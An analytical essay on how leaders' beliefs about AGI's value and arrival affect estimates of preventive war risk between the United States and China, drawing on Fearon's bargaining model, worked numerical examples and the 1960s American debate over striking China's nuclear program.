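# Modeling leaders' beliefs about AGI in estimates of war risk

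## Preventive war, AGI and war-risk estimates

A preventive attack is a state's use of force, including sabotage or cyberattack, to stop a rival from becoming more powerful later. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, has given strategists a new reason to worry about such attacks. If leaders in Beijing came to think that American AI companies were about to give Washington an unbeatable lead, they might prefer to strike before that happened. Leaders in Washington might reason the same way about Chinese laboratories. Several researchers have tried to estimate how likely such a war is. Their estimates depend both on assumptions about the technology and on assumptions about what the two governments believe about it, which are easy to confuse.

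### Preventive, preemptive and accidental war

A preventive attack is an attack on a threat that is still growing. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who ran a serious risk of a general war partly because they feared what would follow if Russian military power kept rising. Preventive attack covers much more than invasion. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the strategist Karl Mueller lists data centers, chip factories, power supplies and individual researchers among the possible targets. The means range from missiles to malware and assassination.

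A preemptive attack is a response to an enemy attack that seems imminent. For example, a government preempts if its satellites show enemy crews preparing missiles for launch and it fires first. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal, while merely preventive war usually is not.

A third route to war is accidental escalation, in which an incident grows into fighting without either government having set out to weaken its rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, in the sense that somebody always decides to fight. That may be right, but a decision leaders make during a crisis differs from a plan to stop a rival's AI program, so the two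 need separate models.

Writers on AI sometimes call preventive war "preemptive." *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the word for a strike on American data centers meant to stop an unfinished project. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, uses it for war in the years before one state builds superintelligence.

### Why governments fight when they could bargain

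Wars are hard to explain because both sides lose lives and money that a settlement would have saved. Two governments that fight over a province, for example, could have agreed beforehand to whatever division the war produced.

Fearon asks why governments go to war when a settlement would leave both sides better off. In his example, two players can split $100 in any way they both accept, or either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for them than fighting. More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as fractions of the stake. Any division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>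 is then better for both than war, provided neither side likes gambling for its own sake. This range widens as the costs of war rise.

One answer is private information. Suppose each player is certain of winning. Each now values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon points out that there can be only one true probability of victory, but the two governments act on their own estimates of it, and the room for a bargain shrinks once those estimates add up to more than one. In principle they could share what they know, but each gains by bluffing, so neither can trust what the other says. In 1904 Japanese leaders understood the military balance in Northeast Asia far better than the Tsar's advisers did. If they had announced that their army was stronger than it looked, the Russians would not have believed them, and explaining how they meant to win might have spoiled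 the plan.

The other answer is the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side has secrets. A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future power, because no court or police force can hold governments to their promises. Extending the $100 example to three rounds shows how this can cause a war. Each round brings a new $100 to divide, and a single war settles all the remaining rounds. In the first round, each side is equally likely to win a war, but from the second round on, the rising state would win nine times in ten.

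- If the declining state fights now, it expects half of $300, less $20: $130.
- If it waits, the most that the rising state can hand over in the first round is the whole $100. After that a war would be worth nothing to the declining state (a tenth of the remaining $200, less $20), so the rising state can keep everything. Waiting brings $100.

The declining state fights, even though both states would have preferred an even split in every round, which would have brought each of them $150. The rising state could promise such a split, but it would have every reason to break the promise once the odds had moved in its favor. Fearon's own model has an unlimited number of rounds, and he reduces the declining state's choice to an inequality between its expected loss of power and its costs of war.

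On this account, the declining state attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. This can happen without any misunderstanding, since in Fearon's model both governments agree about the balance of power and understand each other's motives perfectly. Russian leaders in 1914 might have been glad to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for safety from a German attack, but once Russia was stronger, it would have pushed for concessions there and Austria would have had to give way. Fearon thinks this reasoning made Berlin much more willing to run a risk that also had other sources, but he does not claim that it produced the First World War by itself.

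Most formal work after Fearon's article concentrated on private information. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this focus gives an odd reading of some history. British leaders became more willing to fight in 1939 as they grew surer of what Hitler wanted, whereas learning about an opponent should make war less likely if private information is its only cause. Powell also traces both preventive and preemptive war to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. In the preventive case, the shift comes from armies or economies growing at different rates. In the preemptive case, it comes from waiting, which gives the other side the chance to strike first. Bargaining breaks down when the shift from one round to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by keeping the peace. A slower shift can pass without war because the two sides can keep adjusting their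 terms.

Powerful AI might make the commitment problem unusually bad. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use such AI to threaten their survival. A penalty that would hold the United States to its promise today might look trivial compared with the gains from dominance. The officials who made the promise might also have left office or changed their minds by the time it mattered. Fearon's model leaves out this difficulty because motives in it never change. Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise is hard to make if everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain these powers, but more feasible if rivals are unsure.

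### AGI and decisive advantage

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. This is close to common usage, though many writers add further requirements. The RAND collection's editors observe that most definitions include some degree of autonomy, and Mueller requires that the system be able to improve itself. Katzke and Futerman write instead about superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because it makes the clearest case for a military advantage. Rendall and his coauthors report that a few people think AGI has already arrived.

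These differences complicate modeling war. Two forecasts of "when AGI arrives" may refer to different events. An official who pictures a very good office assistant will also fear a rival's AGI less than one who pictures the equivalent of millions of researchers working around the clock.

A decisive advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. Patell and Guest use a stricter definition, which also requires that the holder be able to keep that position indefinitely.

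The argument that AGI would give the leading state a lasting advantage starts with the speed of research. AI coding agents already do much of the engineering behind new AI systems. If AI can improve its successors, and they can improve theirs even faster, progress might accelerate into what researchers call an intelligence explosion, and a lead of some months could grow into a gap that the follower never closes. Mueller groups the ways AGI's advocates hope to turn such a gap into power into four kinds: weapons and cyberattacks that no rival could withstand, defenses that could stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, expects states with superintelligence to have "complete dominance" over those without it. *The three main doctrines on the future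 of AI* (2025) cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for the related view that a temporary lead could become a durable one.

Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions for AGI to lead to preventive war. It must increase a state's military capability very quickly, because otherwise other states would keep pace or intervene to stop it. It must also undermine nuclear deterrence, which Fearon thinks is unlikely.

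### What a war-risk estimate contains

A war-risk estimate is a stated probability of war over a given period, with the assumptions behind it. An invented example is "a 2 percent chance of a US–China war over AI by 2035, if no missile defense works." Burdette and Demelash are less precise. They examine three scenarios and find the probability of preventive war "low in absolute terms", which could mean one in twenty or one in two thousand. They also judge that a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, and that comparison is useful even without numbers.

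There are good reasons to ask only for a probability of war. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke argues that the conditions Fearon describes are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that any sufficient account must leave the outbreak itself partly to chance. He compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. But the probabilities may be hard to check. In the RAND collection, Fearon gives the question of whether the United States and China will fight in 2028 as an example of something even AGI could not predict outright. He is not much more hopeful about forecasts that give odds. Without real test data, he writes, analysts can only build models on many assumptions, and it will be very difficult to tell whether a new forecast improves on the old one or misleads.

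The estimate therefore depends heavily on the model's parameters. These are numbers that the modeler sets before running the model, such as the cost of a war, the chance that a strike on data centers succeeds, or the probability that a rival reaches AGI by 2030. Some parameters describe the world, while others describe what somebody believes about it. With AI, the two kinds are easy to confuse because the modeler and the leader in the model are both unsure about the technology.

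An invented example shows how much hangs on keeping them apart. A modeler thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AGI would bring decisive advantage. The leader in the model will attack a rival's AI program only if the leader puts that chance above 50 percent. The modeler can now do at least three things:

1. Lend the leader the same 30 percent. The leader never attacks, and the estimated risk is zero.
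2. Run the model many times, let AGI bring decisive advantage in 30 percent of the runs, and assume that the leader knows the truth in each. The leader attacks in those runs, and the risk is 30 percent.
3. Ask what this leader actually believes. If the evidence suggests one chance in ten that the leader's figure is above 50 percent, the risk is 10 percent, whatever AGI would really do.

The modeler has the same opinion of the technology in all three cases. In the first, the modeler attributes their own doubt to the leader, and in the second, they treat the leader as certain. The third is the only case in which the modeler treats the leader's belief as a separate unknown, which adds the difficulty of finding out what leaders think.

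Published arguments also depend on assumptions about what leaders believe, usually without numbers. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are rational and well informed about what superintelligence would mean. They state this assumption openly because they want to test the case for racing on its own premises, and they accept that a government unaware of the stakes would lack the motive to race. Rendall and his coauthors think policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would lower the risk of preventive war even if the danger were real. Patell and Guest distinguish three claims that a rival of the United States might doubt: that decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get it, and that Washington would want to use it to destroy other states. A leader who is sure of one claim could still doubt the next.

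The modeler's own uncertainty about AI still matters, because a leader's opinion can't change whether AGI arrives by a given year or whether bombing a data center would delay it. Anyone estimating war risk therefore has to decide whether to include their own uncertainty about AI, the leader's, or both, and where each should enter the model.

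## Why the decision to attack depends on belief

The case for modeling leaders' beliefs separately from the facts about AGI has four steps:

1. A leader decides whether to attack by comparing the expected results of attacking with the expected results of waiting.
2. Those expectations rest on what the leader believes, because the results lie in the future.
3. A leader's beliefs about AGI can be far from the truth.
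4. The probability of a deliberate attack therefore depends on what leaders believe, and a modeler who puts in the truth about AGI instead may get that probability badly wrong.

If leaders were always right about AGI, a modeler could use the facts in place of leaders' beliefs and get the same estimate of war risk. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how wrong leaders are likely to be.

Karl Mueller argued in September 2025, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that even leaders moved toward war by hatred, hubris or confusion must still decide that force is a good idea, given what they believe about its consequences. They compare an attack with the status quo, so even one with poor prospects can appeal to them if peace looks worse. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, whose leaders began a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He finds it plausible that Chinese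 leaders who faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI would feel similarly desperate.

Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes economies and armies will then need more than a few years to absorb it. For deterrence, though, he thinks the pace of progress and the effects of AGI "matter less than decisionmakers' beliefs and expectations" about them. In his account, a preventive attacker may be trying to stop "real or imagined progress."

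Mistaken beliefs could make war more or less likely. The collection's editors point out that even if Fearon is right to doubt that AGI will undermine nuclear deterrence, a leader who fears that it will might strike anyway. But Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first because they expect China to make better use of the technology. Or they might doubt that Washington could control a system that a private laboratory had built. Leaders who believed either of these things would have little reason to attack, however powerful AGI turned out to be.

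Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure. He admits that the US government has little influence on beliefs about AGI compared with companies that talk up the technology to attract investment. If he is right, a pitch to investors could raise the risk of war even if the technology has not changed.

### The attack condition

A simple inequality makes the argument easier to examine. Suppose a leader thinks that a rival, if left alone, will gain dominance with probability *p*, and that this would cost the leader's own state *L*. The expected loss from waiting is *p* × *L*. An attack costs *C* whether or not it works, and it has a chance *q* of preventing the dominance that would otherwise have come. The expected loss from attacking is then *C* + (1 − *q*) × *p* × *L*. Attacking is better than waiting when

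*q* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

The leader attacks when they expect the attack to prevent a greater loss than it would cause them. All four quantities in the formula are the leader's own estimates.

This is a simplified variant of Fearon's inequality, which Volpe (2018) quotes in *Article Review 91*. The product *p* × *L* stands for the declining state's expected loss of power. The variant adds the term *q* because war settles the dispute in Fearon's model, whereas a government that bombs a data center might find a year later that its rival has built another.

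Suppose two leaders face the same rival, with the same laboratories and weapons. For illustration, both put the loss at *L* = 100, the chance that a missile strike would work at *q* = 0.5, and its cost at *C* = 30. They differ only in their values of *p*.

- The first leader thinks that the rival has a 20 percent chance of gaining dominance. A strike would avert an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10, which is less than 30, so this leader does not attack.
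- The second leader puts the chance at 80 percent. A strike would avert an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40, and this leader attacks.

With these numbers, a leader attacks once *p* passes 0.6 (30 divided by 50). A modeler who accepts the other three values therefore needs to estimate the probability that the leader's *p* is above 0.6. A rise in the leader's estimate from 0.55 to 0.65 leads to an attack, but a larger rise from 0.2 to 0.5 does not. Real decisions are surely less clear-cut, and chance plays a part in any outbreak of war, so a modeler might have the probability of attack rise gradually as the expected benefit overtakes the cost.

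The cost *C* also depends on how the leader expects the other side to respond. Katzke and Futerman regard full-scale nuclear retaliation as a threat comparable to letting a rival finish its superintelligence. If a nuclear war also counts as a loss of 100, then *C* = 30 could represent a 30 percent chance that the strike leads to one. A leader who expected a limited strike to bring only a limited war, which Katzke and Futerman consider possible, would use a smaller *C*.

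Mueller notes that some attacks on AI targets need very little investment, and that a state has little reason to hold back from such an attack even if it will probably fail. Suppose both leaders can order covert sabotage as an alternative to missiles, with a 10 percent chance of success and a cost of 1. The table shows the expected benefit of each option minus its cost, again with illustrative numbers.

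| Option | Leader with *p* = 0.2 | Leader with *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile strike (*q* = 0.5, *C* = 30) | 10 − 30 = −20 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Sabotage (*q* = 0.1, *C* = 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 8 − 1 = 7 |

The less worried leader now orders sabotage, and the more worried one still prefers missiles. So belief can affect the kind of attack as well as whether one happens. An estimate of "the risk of preventive attack" that counts sabotage and missile strikes together would miss most of the difference between these leaders.

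The condition assumes that a leader must attack now or never, although a leader could wait a year for better information, at the risk that the rival's program would by then be harder to destroy. It also assumes that a failed attack leaves the rival no more dangerous than before. And *p* combines at least two opinions, about whether the rival will reach AGI and whether AGI would bring dominance. A leader with *p* = 0.2 might think that AGI is decades away, or that it is close but overrated. News of a breakthrough in a rival's laboratory would alarm the first leader much more than the second.

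### Kennedy, Johnson and China's bomb

In the early 1960s, American presidents faced a similar choice as officials in Washington discussed whether to use force to stop China from building an atomic bomb. China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964, almost eleven months after Lyndon Johnson succeeded John F. Kennedy.

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to trace what each administration did. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test might be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president considered a nuclear China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to put pressure on Beijing, from diplomacy and sabotage to air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. They warned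 that open force was unrealistic, and that Soviet cooperation might decide whether air strikes brought escalation or a quick Chinese surrender. In July, Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested. In September he discussed a commando raid on the nuclear sites with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, but wondered whether the planes would be shot down on the way.

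The political scientist Rachel Whitlark thinks that Kennedy and Johnson differed because of beliefs they held before taking office. Her 2017 article "Nuclear Beliefs," which Volpe reviews, distinguishes pessimists, who expect the spread of nuclear weapons to have dire consequences, from optimists, who expect the bomb to make its owners cautious. An optimist who also thinks that a particular adversary can be deterred is unlikely even to consider military options. Kennedy was a pessimist, and he doubted that anyone could deter a nuclear-armed Mao Zedong. Whitlark calls Johnson a "weak optimist," who trusted nuclear deterrence and did not feel threatened enough to justify a preventive strike. Whitlark's *All Options on the Table* applies the argument to other American presidents and to Israeli prime ministers, and again gives more weight to the leader's outlook than to institutions.

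Neither Kennedy nor Johnson attacked China, so the comparison is about how seriously each considered it. Whitlark judges this by whether the leader set part of the national security apparatus to work on it and asked for feasibility studies. Volpe objects that Johnson hardly needed to ask, because the studies Kennedy had ordered were ready when Johnson took over. After China's nuclear test, Johnson also appointed a group of outside advisers, the Gilpatric Committee, which included destroying China's nuclear capability by force among its options. Whitlark does not count this because the members were not government officials. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* describes Johnson's top aides debating an attack in early 1964, with Bundy scrawling "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. Johnson's administration was clearly still discussing force,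 whatever Johnson himself thought of it.

Circumstances had also changed by 1964. By late summer, American intelligence expected a test soon, and Volpe suggests that Johnson may have decided it was too late to prevent one. Burr and Richelson report that his administration also wanted to avoid a confrontation during his election campaign. Either change would have made most presidents more reluctant to attack, whatever they believed about nuclear weapons.

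The lack of Soviet support is a weaker explanation. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) documents a September 1964 meeting at which Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack but were still interested in acting jointly with Moscow. Yet after Khrushchev rebuffed Kennedy in July 1963, a Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs within days for a plan to bomb the Chinese facilities, and the talks about a commando raid came even later.

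The advice had changed too. In 1963 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, wrote a study of what a Chinese bomb would mean. He concluded that it would not alter the military balance in Asia. The United States could strike China while remaining out of range of Chinese weapons, and he thought Beijing wanted the bomb mainly to deter an attack on its own territory. Kennedy probably never saw the study, but President Johnson received a summary in early May 1964. The advice in it was not to attack the nuclear facilities, except possibly as part of a response to major Chinese aggression. Robert Johnson also warned that the United States could not be sure of destroying everything and that China could rebuild. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes a White House aide, Robert Komer, who told Bundy that if the study was right, "there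 would be less incentive for us" to strike.

In the attack condition, Robert Johnson argued for a smaller *L*, a smaller *q* and, because he stressed the political damage of acting without Moscow, a larger *C*. His work did not change the Chinese program, so to the extent that it swayed the president, it did so by changing his beliefs. Those beliefs would then have come from a year of analysis and not from convictions he formed before taking office, which would weaken Whitlark's theory but support the broader claim that beliefs matter. With only two presidents to compare and so many changes at once, we cannot tell how much of the difference belief explains.

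### Models driven by capability

Some models of AI and war give leaders' beliefs a much smaller role. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) starts from a single factor, access to AI capabilities, which it says "overwhelmingly determines" what happens between states. In its model, the leading power's advantage only grows once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research. Unless states agree to prevent this, the race ends in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world, people lose control of the AI, or a trailing superpower attacks the leading power's program. The trailing power attacks when it can see that it is going to lose and has one last chance to prevent it. This happens if AI progress is easy to predict or if the leading power fails to hide its program.

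A model like this has fewer unknowns because it doesn't require a forecast of what members of the Politburo will think about AI. Forecasting AI itself is already difficult. And if AI becomes as powerful as the paper assumes, it is hard to imagine a major government never noticing.

To decide to attack, the trailing power must both see the leader's progress and conclude that this progress will end in its own defeat. The paper moves almost directly from the first step to the second. A government could follow a rival's laboratories closely and still decide that they were just making very profitable software. In effect, the paper assumes that *p* is close to 1 and *L* is enormous as soon as the program is visible or predictable, and with those values almost any attack looks worthwhile.

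Katzke and Futerman are more explicit about what rivals must believe if the United States is to race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war. They describe three ways this might happen: rivals have not grasped what superintelligence means, the United States misleads them about its progress, or China thinks its own chances of winning are good enough that it need not attack. They dismiss the first because the case for racing presupposes that rivals are racing too. They think secrecy is unlikely to work, given the energy, supply chains and researchers that such a project would need. China would be confident enough not to attack only if the race were dangerously close.

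This is a fair reply to people who want the United States to race, but it is less useful for forecasting. American officials might race because they wrongly think China is racing, while leaders in Beijing still see little to fear from superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman can set that combination aside as inconsistent with the argument for racing, but someone estimating the risk of war has to give it a probability.

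### Does belief follow reality?

The strongest reason to model capability instead of belief is that governments are good at finding out what their rivals are doing. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reviews the argument that China would sabotage an American superintelligence project before it finished. He thinks analysts should generally treat China as a competent actor with advanced espionage, and that American projects probably lack the security to keep it out. So whether China believes that American superintelligence would disempower it is "closely related (but not identical)" to whether it really would. Delaney also expects AI to improve over months or years rather than days, which would give China time to notice. He estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence.

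If he is right about Chinese intelligence, modeling belief separately may not be worth the trouble, because it would add parameters that are very hard to measure and that mostly repeat the ones already in the model.

Delaney himself offers two reasons for doubt. First, influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so it could take the Chinese government by surprise. Second, spying on a technology is far easier than predicting its effects. A spy might steal the test results of an unreleased model, but nobody could learn from the laboratory's files how later models will affect the balance of power in ten years. At best the spy could report what the researchers expect, and well-informed people disagree about those effects. In another post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney gives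 a better than 50 percent chance that a country that alone develops superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, while a commenter who had also looked into the question puts it below 10 percent.

Suppose two leaders are certain that a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, and one shares Delaney's view while the other shares the commenter's. If *L* is 100, *q* is 0.5 and *C* is 20, a leader attacks when *p* is above 0.4. The first leader attacks and the second does not. Perfect intelligence about the rival's laboratories would not lead them to the same decision.

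Even a capable intelligence service can misjudge a rival's weapons program. Burr and Richelson show that American analysts misunderstood China's nuclear program, although the United States had spy planes flying from Taiwan and 24 successful satellite missions between January 1961 and June 1963. The analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the first bombs of the other nuclear powers had, but the bomb China tested in 1964 used uranium. They also mistook a nuclear fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. Officials thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was too small to produce weapons-grade material, when it was only months from making enough for a bomb. Taiwan's intelligence services reported that Lanzhou was active, but nobody in Washington seems to have believed them.

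Delaney could fairly answer that the analysts got the date about right. In July 1963 they expected China to test in early 1964 at the earliest, or in late 1964 or 1965 if it ran into normal difficulties. However, they based this forecast partly on a reactor that did not exist.

Agencies within the same government also disagreed. In December 1960 the CIA estimated that China could test a bomb in 1963, but two months later Air Force planners thought a test might come in late 1961. Analysts also disagreed about the danger. Burr (2014) writes in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* that early views from RAND and the State Department's intelligence bureau proved more accurate than an "overwrought" scenario from a Pentagon office. A president's beliefs may therefore depend on which office's memo the president reads. Leaders can also choose badly when their information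 is reasonably good, and Mueller blames major wars in no small part on clever leaders who did so.

Delaney's objection is more persuasive about what a rival's AI can do now than about what it will mean later. A modeler who fully accepts the objection can still use the attack condition by setting the leader's *p* to the modeler's best estimate of the truth. The capability-driven model is then the special case in which the leader makes no mistakes. Evidence can help answer the separate question of how quickly intelligence corrects a leader's mistakes.

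### Where capability still matters

Actual capability still affects the estimate, partly because it changes what leaders see. If AI can break into well-defended military networks, somebody will probably demonstrate it, and officials who ignored speeches about superintelligence may take a breach of their own systems seriously. A modeler can therefore expect *p* to rise with real progress, even if it rises late or too far.

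Capability also affects whether an attack works. The leader decides whether to attack based on *q*, but the result depends on the true chance of success, which may be very different. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. Delaney notes that the computing power behind AI is very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage, though developers might move it underground or spread it over many sites. Leaders may also misjudge the target. If Taiwanese commandos had raided Baotou in 1963 to destroy a plutonium reactor, they would have found a fuel plant.

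What happens after an attack also depends on real capabilities. The victim can't retaliate until it works out who attacked. Mueller thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but quieter sabotage might never be traced. If the program survives, whether the attacker was right to fear it depends on what the technology can do. In Fearon's view, AGI would give its owner only limited leverage over a nuclear-armed state, so an attacker might risk nuclear war to stop a threat that would never have arisen.

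A modeler can therefore use the leader's estimates to predict whether an attack happens and the modeler's own estimates to predict what it accomplishes. The leader in the earlier example believes that *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.5, and so attacks. A modeler who thinks the true figures are 0.3 and 0.1 would still predict the attack, but would give it only a 3 percent chance of preventing dominance that would otherwise have occurred.

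## Beliefs about what AGI would be worth

A leader's stakes belief is what the leader thinks a state would gain by getting AGI first, or lose if a rival got it first. This belief sets *L* in the attack condition, *q* × *p* × *L* > *C*. In the examples so far, *p* was the chance that a rival would gain dominance, which depends on both the rival's progress and the value of AGI. From here on, *p* is only the chance that the rival gets AGI first, and *L* is the loss the leader would expect if that happened.

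### The parts of a stakes belief

*L* depends on how much the leader expects AGI to shift power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. A leader who accepts this comparison expects to lose almost everything if a rival builds superintelligence first, while one who thinks AGI will make the rival only somewhat richer and its drones somewhat better expects to lose much less.

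What AGI would be worth also depends on how fast the shift in power would come. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. Fearon is more skeptical, because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to go through factories, budgets and training, and people who want different things have to agree at each step. If the shift is slow, a worried government has time to copy the technology, build more submarines or negotiate.

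The value a leader places on AGI also depends on how long they expect the lead to last. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, write that expectations of an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage would drive an all-out race. A leader could easily expect an overwhelming advantage but doubt that it would endure. Some analysts think that espionage would soon wipe out any lead. Patell and Guest add that a rival might expect to catch up, or to find a strategic advantage outside AI. An American promise of restraint would then need to hold only until that happened.

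Finally, the leader has to guess what the winner would do with its power. British governments do not treat the American nuclear arsenal as a threat, although it could destroy their country.

A simple formula combines these judgments. Suppose a state's present position is worth 10 points a year to its leader, who looks ten years ahead, so that losing everything at once costs 100. Let *s* be the fraction of that position the state would lose once the shift was complete, *r* the number of years the shift takes, *T* the number of years until the rival's lead ends, and *a* the chance that the rival uses its power aggressively. If the loss builds up evenly over the *r* years, then

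*L* = *a* × *s* × 10 × (*T* − *r*/2).

The table starts with a leader who expects the worst and then adds one doubt at a time. The last column assumes an attack with *q* = 0.5 and *C* = 20.

| What the leader expects | *s* | *r* | *T* | *a* | *L* | Attacks if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, immediate, lasting defeat | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.40 |
| The same, but over four years | 1 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 80 | 0.50 |
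| The same, but for only six years | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 60 | 0.67 |
| The same, but losing only half | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 50 | 0.80 |
| The same, but with even odds of aggression | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.80 |
| All four doubts together | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 10 | never |

Each doubt alone leaves *L* at 50 or more, but together they reduce it to 10. At that value, no evidence about the rival's progress could justify this attack, so a leader can take AGI quite seriously and still be far from going to war over it.

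The formula counts a slow shift only as a smaller loss, but in Powell's account a slow shift also makes it easier to keep adjusting the terms of peace. The formula also treats the four judgments as independent. Patell and Guest cite the adage that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and suggest that a rival may expect American intentions to worsen as the United States approaches dominance. For a leader who thinks this way, *a* rises with *s*.

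### Why a yes or no is not enough

A model that records only the probability a leader gives to decisive advantage leaves out what the leader expects if AGI falls short of that. A modeler could end up with such a model by following the many discussions that treat decisive advantage as something a state either gets or doesn't, such as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025).

Suppose two leaders both think AGI has a 20 percent chance of giving a rival decisive advantage, which they would count as a loss of 100. The first thinks AGI will otherwise change little, so *L* is 20. The second thinks that even without decisive advantage, the rival would gain enough to push the leader's country out of its own region, a loss of 40, so *L* is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52. If both are 90 percent sure that the rival will get AGI first, and an attack has *q* = 0.5 and *C* = 20, the expected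 benefit of attacking is 9 for the first leader and 23.4 for the second, so only the second attacks because only that benefit exceeds *C*.

Moderate expectations like the second leader's are also common among scholars. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) expects AGI to give its owner military advantages but takes no firm position on how soon it might arrive.

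Recording only a yes or no is worse. Both leaders think decisive advantage is unlikely, so a modeler might record "no" and set *L* to zero. But even the first leader would order the covert sabotage in the earlier example, because its expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8, given its 10 percent chance of success, and its cost is only 1.

If the modeler represents the leader's expectations about AGI as a distribution, *L* is its mean. The modeler's uncertainty about that distribution goes into the probability of an attack.

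### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

Burdette and Demelash built a framework for judging when leaders would attack over AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes its four variables:

1. what kind of shift in the balance of power the leader expects
2. how well different preventive strategies would work
3. how much those strategies would cost
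4. how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

The first variable covers the size, speed and duration of the shift, the second and third correspond to *q* and *C*, and the fourth covers the rival's intentions. Burdette and Demelash count excessive demands from a stronger rival as conflict, even if the rival never invades. This fits Fearon's view that declining states fight to avoid a bad peace.

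They think attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. The danger would be lower if AGI spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces. Spreading AI development over many hardened data centers would also reduce the danger, because it lowers *q*.

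Even so, Burdette and Demelash consider war improbable. They write that leaders might go to war if they believed all of the following: AGI will shift power decisively and irrevocably, the shift will leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, force can prevent the shift, and an attack will not set off a general war that destroys them anyway. If, for illustration, a leader had a 30 percent chance of holding each belief and the four were independent, the chance of holding them all would be below 1 percent (0.3<sup>4</sup>).

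These beliefs are unlikely to be independent, though. An adviser who persuades a president that AGI is decisive may also argue that the data centers are easy to hit. If accepting each belief raised the chance of accepting the next to two in three, the combined figure would be about 9 percent. How low the combined figure is depends a great deal on how such beliefs are correlated, and there is little evidence about that. Patell and Guest place the estimate by Burdette and his coauthors at the low end of current estimates, and the one by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his coauthors at the high end.

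Burdette and Demelash also applied their framework to three scenarios for how preventive pressure could turn into military action. From these, they concluded that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

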